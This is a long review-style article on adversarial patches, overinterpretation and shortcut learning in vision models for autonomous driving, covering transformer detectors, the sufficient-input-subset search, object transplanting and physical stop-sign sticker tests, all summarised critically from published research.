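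The researchers trace both results to attention. DeiT gave little weight to squares with natural corruption, but an adversarial patch could raise its own weight. Their comparison with other designs supports this explanation. Mixer-MLP, which also cuts the image into squares but has no attention, was about as robust as ResNet. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. Reducing the differences between attention scores also made ViT harder to fool. In the 400-token example, halving all the scores would cut the gap from 8 to 4 and the weight from 88% to 12%.

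The size of the difference depends on where the patch is. ResNet-50 is most sensitive at the centre of the image, so the corner patch in Lovisotto's main test favoured it. When the team moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while that of the base-size DeiT at 224 pixels fell only from 13.1% to 11.7%, so the transformer was still less accurate, but by a smaller margin. Training also matters. Gu and colleagues found that two common normalisation techniques could significantly change a ResNet's robustness, so comparing two networks that were trained differently may reveal little about their designs.

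ViT's squares also make a patch sensitive to small shifts. When Gu's team moved a finished patch by 16 pixels, so that it exactly filled the next square, it still fooled the small DeiT in 8.43% of cases, compared with 0.27% when they moved it by one pixel. A pattern on a roadside object would rarely stay aligned with the squares while the car moves. But an attacker can also prepare a patch for an unaligned position, and patches prepared this way fooled DeiT 47.9% of the time.

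Most of these attackers had full access to the network. Without it, an attacker must make a patch on one network and hope it works on another. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed for convolutional networks fooled transformer classifiers at rates between 40.04% and 99.97%. The rate for DINOv3, a current model, was 65.17%. *AdvSerial* (2026), which tested pedestrian detectors, found that patches made on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time. Patches made on YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR, but only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which is convolutional.

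The results for detectors therefore do not show that one design is consistently more robust. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, applied whole-image attacks to DETR on COCO and on KITTI, a driving dataset, and found it about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors. They also argue that digital patches are less practical than subtle changes, because patches are visible and their effect depends on their position. The best-supported conclusion about patches applies only to some transformers. Classifiers that let every region attend to every other are easier to fool with a well-aligned patch when the attacker has full access, and restricting attention to local windows can remove the difference.

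### Newer detectors and views from several cameras

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few points, for example four, that the network selects based on the query. A key outside those points gets no weight, however high its score would have been. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), Alam, Alouani and colleagues found that attacks like Lovisotto's had little effect on Deformable DETR, even with larger patches.

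But the choice of points also depends on the image, so a patch can change which points the queries use. Alam and colleagues used such attacks to reduce average precision to 0% while changing less than 0.4% of the image. In one version, a patch redirected the queries to a second patch, which contained the pattern that disrupted detection. The researchers had full access to the network and tested the attacks on only 40 images. Networks with more attention layers were harder to attack.

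Jayasundara's team extended their whole-image attack to six versions of DINO, a detector with deformable attention (unrelated to the DINOv3 classifier). The largest version has over a billion parameters, and its mAP fell from 62.1 to 11.56. The mAP of the others fell below 6. Random changes of the same strength barely affected the two detectors the team tried them on. The attack aimed to spread each object's attention evenly over everything it could read, so detection can also fail when no region dominates. Because the attack altered the whole image, these results do not show what a small patch would do. The altered pixels also pass through the network's earlier layers, so the change in attention may not cause all the damage.

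A patch's effect may still depend on distance in practice. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that attention changed most near the patch. They argue that objects and background have such different features that one patch can hardly attract both. Their attack therefore targets only the object the patch sits on, and in tests across several transformer detectors it transferred better than earlier methods.

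Tests of transformer detectors are still uncommon in some fields. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review of 107 papers, found 26 that used a specific detector. Of those, 21 used YOLO and four used transformer-based or similar detectors.

When a system merges several cameras, a patch in one view can also affect detections that rely on the others. Alam and colleagues attacked MVDeTr, which projects features from seven cameras onto a shared ground plane and combines them with deformable attention. Patches covering 0.1% of the total camera area, about three squares of 46 by 46 pixels, reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. The attack worked even with patches in only some of the cameras, because a token from one view can attend to all the other views. The dataset shows pedestrians filmed by cameras with overlapping views. The views from a car's cameras usually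 overlap much less, so the result may not apply directly to cars.

Driving systems often merge their camera images into a top-down map, known as a bird's-eye view (BEV). In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) designed a single object that, when placed in the scene, made several BEV detectors less accurate from different viewpoints and distances. They conclude that these detectors rely too much on context. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that a camouflage pattern severely reduced the performance of BEV models, including BEVFormer. Further training on 500 examples of the camouflage recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from training and not just from the design. But the training and the test used the same type of camouflage, so the improvement may not extend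 to new patterns.

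## When pixels unrelated to the object are enough

A patch works because someone chose its pixels, but a few pixels in an unaltered photograph can also be enough for a network to give a confident answer. These pixels sometimes lie outside the object that the network identifies. Researchers look for them by covering as much of the image as they can while the network still gives the same confident answer.

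### How to find a sufficient input subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, describe a search that works on any classifier. It treats the network as a function f that gives the confidence in one class for an image x. The user picks a threshold τ, for example 0.9, which the full image must already reach. Masking a pixel means replacing its colour with an average from the dataset, which should carry little evidence for any class. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

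f(x(S)) ≥ τ

where x(S) is the image with every pixel outside S masked. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the search works by elimination:

1. Mask each visible pixel on its own and note the confidence that remains. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss left the confidence highest.
2. Repeat until the whole image is blank, and record the order.
3. Restore pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels form the subset.
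4. Mask this subset in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another. Stop when they can no longer reach τ.

The second step has to continue to the blank image, because the confidence sometimes drops below τ and then rises again with fewer pixels.

Suppose a crop has only four regions and the threshold is 0.9. The table gives the confidence in "stop sign" after masking each region that is still visible.

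| Still visible | Without road | Without pole | Without sign | Without sky | Region removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, pole, sign, sky | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Road |
| Pole, sign, sky | – | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Pole |
| Sign, sky | – | – | 0.94 | 0.92 | Sign |

The search masks the sky last. The sky alone gives a confidence of 0.94, so it is the first sufficient subset. The sign alone gives 0.92 in the table, and a second search, with the sky masked, would find it. Anyone who stopped after the first search would attribute the decision to the sky and miss that the sign could also support it.

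The search guarantees that masking any one pixel of a subset brings the confidence below τ. The subset may not be the smallest possible, because the search tries only one order of elimination. Masking all the subsets it finds always changes the decision, so they must contain some of the evidence the network needed.

### The cost of the search and a faster version

For an image with p pixels, the search runs the network p + (p − 1) + … + 1 times, or p(p + 1)/2. A CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 524,800 runs, which took Carter, Jain and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels needs about 4 billion runs, and a driving frame of 1920 by 1080 would need more than 2 trillion.

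The team therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. One gradient calculation estimates how much masking each pixel in the image would change the confidence. The algorithm masks the 100 pixels whose masking should lower the confidence least, recalculates the gradient and repeats. An ImageNet image takes about 900 gradient calculations, and the researchers could process 32 images in one or two minutes. The driving frame would take about 20,700, which is feasible for auditing selected frames but not for checking every frame on the road.

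Masking a pixel can be too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect well. Removing 100 pixels together also ignores how they interact. The algorithm may therefore discard useful pixels early and end with a larger subset than necessary. The final subset is still sufficient, because the algorithm checks the network's confidence on it directly.

### Sky in place of a traffic light

Carter's team used the faster version on Inception v3, a convolutional classifier with 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On average, Inception v3 needed only 9.14% of an image, or about 8,200 of 89,401 pixels, to reach 90% confidence. The share varied widely between classes, from 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound".

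These pixels were often in surprising places. In an image of a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and in an image of a giant panda, they included the bamboo. In the examples for "traffic light" and "street sign", they lay in the sky. Over a random sample of 1,000 images, the subsets clustered along the borders, although objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that engineers should check carefully for overinterpretation in any autonomous vehicle that depends on such models.

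The researchers could run the original search on CIFAR-10. They trained three convolutional network designs and kept the 5% of each image's pixels (51 pixels) that remained longest during the elimination. They also trained new networks on these reduced images, and on images that kept a random 5% of their pixels.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy, from Carter and colleagues | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
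| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when 95% of the image was missing, and on average they were slightly more confident than on the full image. This is partly because the search chose the pixels that best preserved each network's own prediction, and there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. The second row shows only that a subset that preserves the prediction exists for nearly every image.

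To test whether people could make sense of the pixels, the researchers asked four participants to classify 100 of the reduced images. Their accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see the full images. It rose to 40.0% when 30% of the pixels were visible and 68.2% when half were. These results support the claim that the subsets look meaningless, but they do not show that the pixels lie outside the object, since people would also struggle to recognise a cat from 51 scattered pixels of its fur.

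### What retraining on the subsets adds

The retraining experiment was meant to rule out the possibility that a network is confident about nonsense simply because it is overconfident about everything. If new networks trained on the reduced images can correctly classify reduced test images, the selected pixels must carry real information about the class. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are valid statistical signals in the dataset, which is why ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal the problem.

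However, another of their results suggests that the retrained networks may have partly learned to infer the first network's prediction. ResNet20 scored 92.5% on full images but 94.9% when the researchers trained and tested it on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 dropped from 95.2% to 92.5% on pixels that ResNet20 had selected. In both cases, the retrained network scored about as well as the network that selected the pixels had scored on full images. The first network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, even in the test images, so the pixels' colours and positions may carry information about that prediction.

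Random pixels avoid this problem because no network selected them. They were enough for about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, five times the rate for guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% for a selected 10%. A random 10% of a photograph's pixels still gives a coarse picture of everything in it, including the object, so high accuracy on sparse images does not by itself mean that the network used the background.

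### Why a sufficient subset may not explain the decision

The networks that produced the subsets had never seen masked images in training. The standard Inception v3, also trained on full images, classified only 0.75% of images correctly when given a random 10% of the pixels, while a retrained version reached 64.5% on the same kind of input. The standard network therefore could not use information that those pixels contained. Its confidence on a mostly blank image may be a poor guide to how it handles a normal one.

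The subsets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8%, and the other two designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns are enough to classify CIFAR-10 images and that each network learns its own. The search may also have found combinations of pixels that only that network responds to, and only on that kind of blank background.

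Several subsets of pixels can each be enough for one image, as in the example with the sign and the sky, but on CIFAR-10 the researchers calculated only one per image. In the traffic-light image, the sky pixels were enough for the answer, but the lamp might have been enough too. The result therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the sky. Testing that would require changing the sky while leaving the lamp visible.

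The position of the selected pixels depends on details of the search. For ResNet20, they clustered along the bottom border. The researchers traced this to how the algorithm broke ties between pixels whose removal had the same effect. When they broke ties with tiny random numbers instead, the pixels moved towards the centre. The faster version of the search, run on CIFAR-10 for comparison, found different subsets from the original, with many pixels at the edges. Since the ImageNet results come only from the faster version, the algorithm may explain some of the concentration of pixels at the borders. Carter and colleagues reply correctly that every subset is sufficient whichever algorithm found it, but this does not establish that the network normally relies more on border pixels.

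Overconfidence accounts for a smaller part of the effect. The researchers calibrated the networks, adjusting their confidence scores to match their actual accuracy more closely. The average subset of pixels that gave 99% confidence then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image for ResNet18 and from 2.4% to 2.9% for ResNet20. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached 99%.

Even allowing for these objections, a classifier given only some patches of sky should not report a traffic light with 90% confidence. But the experiments do not show how often this fault causes an error in a normal photograph, and they tested classifiers on general-purpose images. Sky appears in almost every frame a driving detector processes, usually without a traffic light in it, and the detector's training penalises boxes on empty background. Sky alone should therefore be a much weaker cue for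 a driving detector than for a classifier trained on photographs with a single label each.

### Smaller subsets on wrong answers, and two partial remedies

For all three CIFAR-10 networks and at every threshold, the subsets were smaller when the network misclassified the full image than when it classified it correctly. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which should have made the subsets larger, since fewer pixels can be removed before confidence falls below the threshold. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that relying on a few meaningless pixels leads to mistakes. But the finding is a correlation, and an image that is difficult for other reasons might produce both a small subset and a wrong answer.

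The team tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble, which averages the logits of several separately trained networks. A pixel subset that is enough for one network to make a confident prediction is rarely enough for another, so the ensemble needs a subset that works for several networks at once. Its subsets were larger than those of the individual networks, and using five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with blur, noise and similar damage, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.0%.

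The second remedy, input dropout, sets a random 20% of the input pixels to zero during training and testing, so the network cannot depend on any particular few pixels. It also made the subsets larger.

| Accuracy without → with input dropout | Ordinary test images | Damaged images (CIFAR-10-C) | New test images (CIFAR-10.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% → 91.0% | 69.4% → 75.5% | 84.0% → 81.9% |
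| ResNet18 | 95.2% → 94.2% | 75.1% → 80.4% | 88.9% → 86.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% → 91.1% | 74.1% → 80.4% | 86.2% → 81.0% |

Dropout helped with damaged images but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of undamaged images collected in a similar way to the original. It probably made the networks less sensitive to missing or noisy pixels, which is useful when a camera is dirty, without making them better at recognising objects in new photographs. A larger subset of pixels is only indirect evidence that a decision has a better basis, because the extra pixels can also lie in the background. Carter and colleagues recommend both remedies for high-stakes uses but regard neither as a substitute for better training data.

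### Checking a stop-sign recogniser

Engineers could use the same search to test a network before it goes into a car. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* gives the example of a network that recognises stop signs. An engineer would find the smallest part of an image that the network still confidently labels as a stop sign. If that part is a tree branch, or reflects a particular time of day, the car might stop where there is no sign.

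This is a sensible way to find possible faults, but the objections above affect how to run the search. The engineer should look for all the subsets in an image, since one may fall on the sign and another on the branch. Repeating the search with another mask colour and another way of breaking ties would show which subsets depend on the method. If branches keep appearing in the subsets over many images, the decisive test is to run the network on ordinary photographs of similar branches without a stop sign. Detecting a stop sign in one of these photographs would be a real fault on realistic input.

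The search can also apply to a detector if f is the confidence of one box. It would then quickly discard most of the frame, and it would be interesting to see how much of the final subset lies inside the box.

MIT EECS mostly blames the datasets. One of its suggestions is to train networks on objects in front of uninformative backgrounds. This could stop a network from associating road signs with trees, but the network could no longer learn from real backgrounds what is not a sign.

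### Shortcuts that people can understand

It is easier to see why a network might learn to rely on tree branches than on the scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 images. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data. Training reduces the number of wrong outputs, regardless of which features the network uses to produce the right ones. If 950 of 1,000 stop signs in the training set stand next to trees, a network that responds only to trees finds those 950 signs and misses the other 50.

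*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes shortcut features in general as predictive on average but not causally related to the label, so a model that relies on them can have high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy for some groups of images. A test set drawn from the same streets has the same trees, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that trained detectors on data built to link an object's colour to its category. As the link grew stronger, mAP on similarly biased test sets rose, which suggests that the detectors relied more and more on colour. The most biased detector would therefore look best if judged by that score alone.

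An object's surroundings can also be legitimate evidence. The pole and junction around a distant traffic light, for example, help distinguish it from a tail light. Surroundings become a problem when they outweigh the object itself, or when a change in one part of the image alters the detection of an unrelated object elsewhere.

### An elephant that makes a cup disappear

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested detectors by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another, which they call object transplanting. Unlike an adversarial patch, the pasted object was not optimised to fool the network.

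In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. The detector was a version of Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 43 on COCO, the strongest of the five they used. It missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book when the elephant was in several positions, and relabelled a chair as a couch, even where the elephant didn't touch them.

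To measure how common this is, the researchers moved objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. For each position, they matched the detector's boxes with those from the original image and averaged the overlap. A perfect match scores 1, and an image with four objects scores 0.75 if one box disappears and the other three stay the same. The table gives the share of positions where the score fell below each limit.

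| Positions that changed other detections, from Rosenfeld and colleagues | Below 0.5 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other at all | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Unsurprisingly, most of the large changes happened where the pasted object covered another. Without overlap, the score still fell below 0.5 in 4.5% of positions. The limit in the last column counts a box as changed even if it moves by only a few pixels, so the 22.4% there is less worrying than it looks.

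Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes, including non-maximum suppression. If the pasted object hides another object, the detector no longer deletes a weaker box that overlapped the hidden object's box, and the change can spread from box to box. The researchers suspect the main cause is an effect they call feature interference. A detector classifies an object from a rectangular part of the feature map, which includes background in the corners, and the wide receptive fields also bring in pixels from outside the box.

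They illustrated this with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Background both inside and outside the box therefore affected the label, although this is one image and the noise was unlike any real scene.

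The pasted objects had sharp, unnatural edges and often appeared where no such object would be. Both problems make the test images unlike the training data. To reduce the second problem, the researchers copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, and the detector still made mistakes. For example, it labeled the foot of a cow near a television as a remote control. But the copies had the same sharp edges, so this test cannot show how much the context or the editing contributed to the mistakes.

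### Street scenes without cars

Removing an object avoids the unlikely combinations that pasting creates. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) deleted single objects from photographs and used a second network to fill the gap with plausible background. They then checked whether the labels of the remaining objects changed.

Their first test used a classifier for the 80 object types in COCO. For each object, they compared the score for an image without that object with the scores for versions of the image that kept it but had something else removed. A classifier that recognises the object itself should always score the images that contain it higher. In 34% of cases, at least one image with the object scored lower than the image without it. For example, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 for a picture with monitors and no keyboard, and 1.99 for the same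 picture with the keyboard and no monitors. The class "mouse" failed in more than 90% of cases even though its average precision was 0.88, so, as with overinterpretation, a good standard score did not reveal the problem.

The second test is closer to driving. It used UperNet, a network that assigns a category such as "road" or "sidewalk" to every pixel, on ADE20k, a collection of everyday scenes. Deleting a car changed the IoU for road by more than a set amount in 21% of images, and for sidewalk in 22%. In one example, after the car was deleted, UperNet detected a sidewalk that wasn't there. The network seems to use cars to tell roads from sidewalks, which works on busy streets but could fail on empty ones.

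Filling the gap might leave traces that confuse the network. Shetty and colleagues argue against this explanation because only certain pairs of categories were affected, while traces of editing should disturb every pair. They also compared unedited photographs with and without cars.

| IoU on unedited photographs, from Shetty and colleagues | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, no cars |
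|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Training with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

To reduce this effect, they added edited images to the training set so that the network also trained on roads whose cars had been deleted. The share of images in which deleting another object affected a category then fell to 9% for roads and 14% for sidewalks (second row). On real photographs without cars, the IoU rose by 0.04 for roads and 0.06 for sidewalks, closing about a fifth of the gap in each case. Roads without cars probably differ in other ways too, such as more of them being paths or country lanes, so missing cars may explain only part of the lower scores.

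Deleting objects at random reduced UperNet's mean IoU over all categories from 0.377 to 0.320, because it often removed large objects that the second network could not replace convincingly. But favouring objects for deletion that UperNet already recognised easily raised the score slightly, to 0.385.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) summarises several more general remedies from computer vision. One trains the network to reduce its error on the worst-performing group of images instead of its average error, but someone must first label which images a shortcut affects. Another masks the background, which improved results on unfamiliar data. The paper also notes that shortcut learning has received much less attention in robotics than in computer vision.

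### Shortcuts in recent driving systems

Rosenfeld's and Shetty's teams tested networks from 2018 and earlier. More recently, driving researchers have looked for the same problem in planners that learn by imitating what human drivers did in recorded scenes. Such a planner can learn to slow down near a particular building because drivers often slowed there, without learning why they did.

*CausalVAD* (2026) describes how shortcuts can enter at different stages of one system. When recognising objects, the system may use a nearby stroller as evidence for "pedestrian" and give too little weight to the person's appearance. When predicting motion, it may link intersections directly to braking if most of the braking in the training data happened there. The system could then make errors when a pedestrian has no stroller or when the road at an intersection is clear.

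In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SparseDrive, a planner that detects objects in images from six cameras and then plans a path. They used 81 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in which SparseDrive detected 4,016 objects. They set the features of one object at a time to zero, reran the planning stage and measured how far the path moved.

A large change is appropriate if the object is a car braking ahead, so the researchers also needed a measure of relevance that did not come from the planner. They calculated

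relevance = detection confidence × max(path overlap, collision urgency) × class weight

where path overlap describes how far the object is or soon will be in the car's path, and collision urgency rises as the time to a possible collision falls. A vehicle directly ahead scores high. A stationary object far to the side scores zero, since both terms in the maximum are zero.

Relevant objects had an average influence of 0.046 on the path and irrelevant ones 0.005, a ratio of about 9.5. SparseDrive therefore relied mostly on relevant objects. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame averaged 0.048, about the same as the average for relevant objects. Guo and colleagues conclude that the reliance on irrelevant objects is concentrated in a few of them and is occasionally severe.

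That comparison makes the irrelevant objects look worse because it sets the largest of dozens of values in each frame against an average. The formula for relevance can also be wrong. It gives a pedestrian standing beside the road a low score until they move towards it, though a careful driver might already slow down. The team also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, so the planner could not use earlier images as it would on the road.

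When Guo's team then removed the suspicious objects from the planner's input, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They argue that this standard measure depends mainly on the car's own speed and direction and is barely affected by whether the planner uses the right objects. But a small increase would also be expected if some of the removed objects had carried useful information. Only a test in which the car follows its own plan and the scene responds could distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers leave that to future work.

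*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that planners built on vision-language models have improved results in simulated driving, but that it remains unclear whether the gains from adding language come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the text. A model could, for example, learn that "approaching an intersection" usually precedes "slow down" and give a plausible explanation without using the part of the image that should determine whether to slow down.

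## What tests of stickers and patterns on road signs found

Anyone who can reach a road sign can add a misleading region to it, whereas a shortcut comes from the training data. In most of the patch tests so far, the network received the exact pixels an algorithm had chosen. A sticker on a real sign must first be printed, and the camera then records it in changing light as the vehicle approaches. Tests on signs have measured how much of a patch's effect remains under these conditions, and the results range from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers tested and what they counted as a success.

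### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tried to make a classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. One set looked like graffiti and another formed abstract blocks. People could still read the word "STOP" with either set.

The researchers built both classifiers themselves and had full access to them. LISA-CNN is a small network that distinguishes 17 types of American signs, with 91% accuracy on ordinary test images. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection, replacing the German stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. Their algorithm searched for a pattern that worked on average over many views of the sign, because a pattern that fools a network in one photograph often fails in another.

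In the stationary test, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). The steepest angle was 60 degrees, but only at 5 feet, and from 25 feet on they photographed the sign only from straight ahead. They calculated

success rate = positions where the clean sign reads "stop" and the altered sign reads as the chosen speed limit / positions where the clean sign reads "stop"

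The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN in all 15 positions and GTSRB-CNN in 12 (80%). The graffiti stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 10 (66.7%), and four of the five failures were at 5 feet, where a car would have almost passed the sign. The team also put a smartphone camera on a car, drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of these frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5%.

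These rates count the top label, however low its confidence. For the abstract stickers on LISA-CNN, the confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected four of the 15 misreadings. In those four positions, the system would have reported neither a speed limit nor a stop sign. All 12 misreadings by GTSRB-CNN had a confidence above 0.5.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether sticker attacks on stop signs matter in practice. Designing the stickers takes far more effort and expertise than covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with a missing stop sign anyway. This objection is convincing for attacks that only hide a sign, but it is weaker when the car mistakes the sign for a different one, or when the change is so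 inconspicuous that nobody repairs the sign.

### Why a cropped sign is easier to fool than a full frame

Eykholt's team cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos without cropping them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both detected the altered signs about as well as clean ones.

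Lu and colleagues suspect that cropping made the classifiers' task unrealistic. Cutting tightly around a sign and resizing the crop makes a distant sign look much like a near one, so the pattern always appears at about the same size and position. A detector has to find its own box, which is rarely exact. If the box is off by a tenth of the sign's width, the pattern shifts by about three pixels in a crop 32 pixels wide. The classifiers' input was also only 32 by 32 pixels, so fewer pixels may have to change to fool them. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) likewise attributes the stickers' failure to the difference between a crop and the box a detector chooses.

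Eykholt's team tested part of this explanation by cropping the images at random while keeping most of the sign in view. The abstract stickers then produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the label was still wrong in 90% of cases on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN. Loose cropping mainly reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label appeared, so it can't fully explain why the detectors were unaffected. Another likely reason is that the team designed the stickers for two small classifiers, and patterns often fail on networks they weren't designed for.

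In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) ran a better test by designing stickers for a detector, YOLOv2. To hide a stop sign from YOLOv2, a pattern has to keep the "stop sign" score of all 1,805 candidate boxes below the detection threshold. The team's first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they included random sign positions and rotations when calculating the patterns.

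The final version was two rectangular stickers, one above and one below the word "STOP". The researchers filmed the sign while approaching from 30 feet (9 metres) and counted every frame without a detected stop sign as a success. They then ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the stickers.

| Frames with no stop sign detected, from Eykholt and colleagues | Indoors | Outdoors |
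|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, with full access | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, without access | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Stickers can fool detectors, but they were much less effective outdoors and on a different network. They also worked poorly when part of the sign was outside the image. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles blurred the pattern until only the sign's general shape, colour and lettering remained, so the detector recognised the sign.

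The team also tried to make YOLOv2 detect stop signs where there were none, by putting several copies of another sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. From within 10 feet, it did so in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

A pattern strong enough to fool a detector tends to be conspicuous. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, acknowledges that people would probably notice its patterns, although they would still recognise the stop sign.

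### What realistic light and viewing angle changed

Physical tests usually involve one or two signs, because printing and filming are slow. Digital tests can cover thousands of images, but many of them paste a bright, square patch onto an image without adjusting it to the scene. To combine the advantages of both, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 signs in real street photographs, with the information needed to draw a patch on each sign at the correct angle and in matching light.

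To match the angle, the software finds the sign's outline and applies the same perspective to the patch. To match the light, it compares the sign's brightness with that of a standard image of the same sign, and changes every pixel value P of the patch to

P′ = α × P + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a sign in shade has α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. Black then becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so the pattern keeps only 40% of its contrast. The team checked the method on 44 pairs of photographs that showed real signs with and without a printed patch.

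The attacker in these tests has full access to the detector but must use one patch for all signs of a type. This is harder than designing a patch for each photograph, but more realistic for someone who wants to distribute a sticker. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or misclassifies it with the patch. The researchers tested one 10-by-10-inch patch, one 10-by-20-inch patch, and two 10-by-20-inch patches, which cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of a 36-inch-wide stop sign.

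For comparison, the team ran a simpler digital test in which they pasted a standard picture of a patched sign onto random backgrounds and rotated the sign by up to 15 degrees. Both tests used 11 sign classes based on shape and size.

| Attack success, from Hingun and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest patch, simple test | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| Smallest patch, realistic test | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
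| Middle size, simple test | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Middle size, realistic test | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Largest size, simple test | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Largest size, realistic test | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

With the smallest patch, realistic conditions cut the success rate by between 29 and 50 percentage points. Lighting reduced success more than perspective did. When the researchers removed the lighting adjustment but kept the perspective one, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The simple test, which lacked these realistic conditions, also failed to predict which types of sign would be easiest to attack, so researchers can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

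Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested. Their results support this conclusion better than their claim that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs. In the realistic test with 11 classes, even the smallest patch succeeded on 28.0% to 39.2% of signs, and the largest succeeded on more than 80%. In the benchmark's 100-class version, the smallest patch increased the share of missed or misclassified signs by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the largest by 46 to 54.

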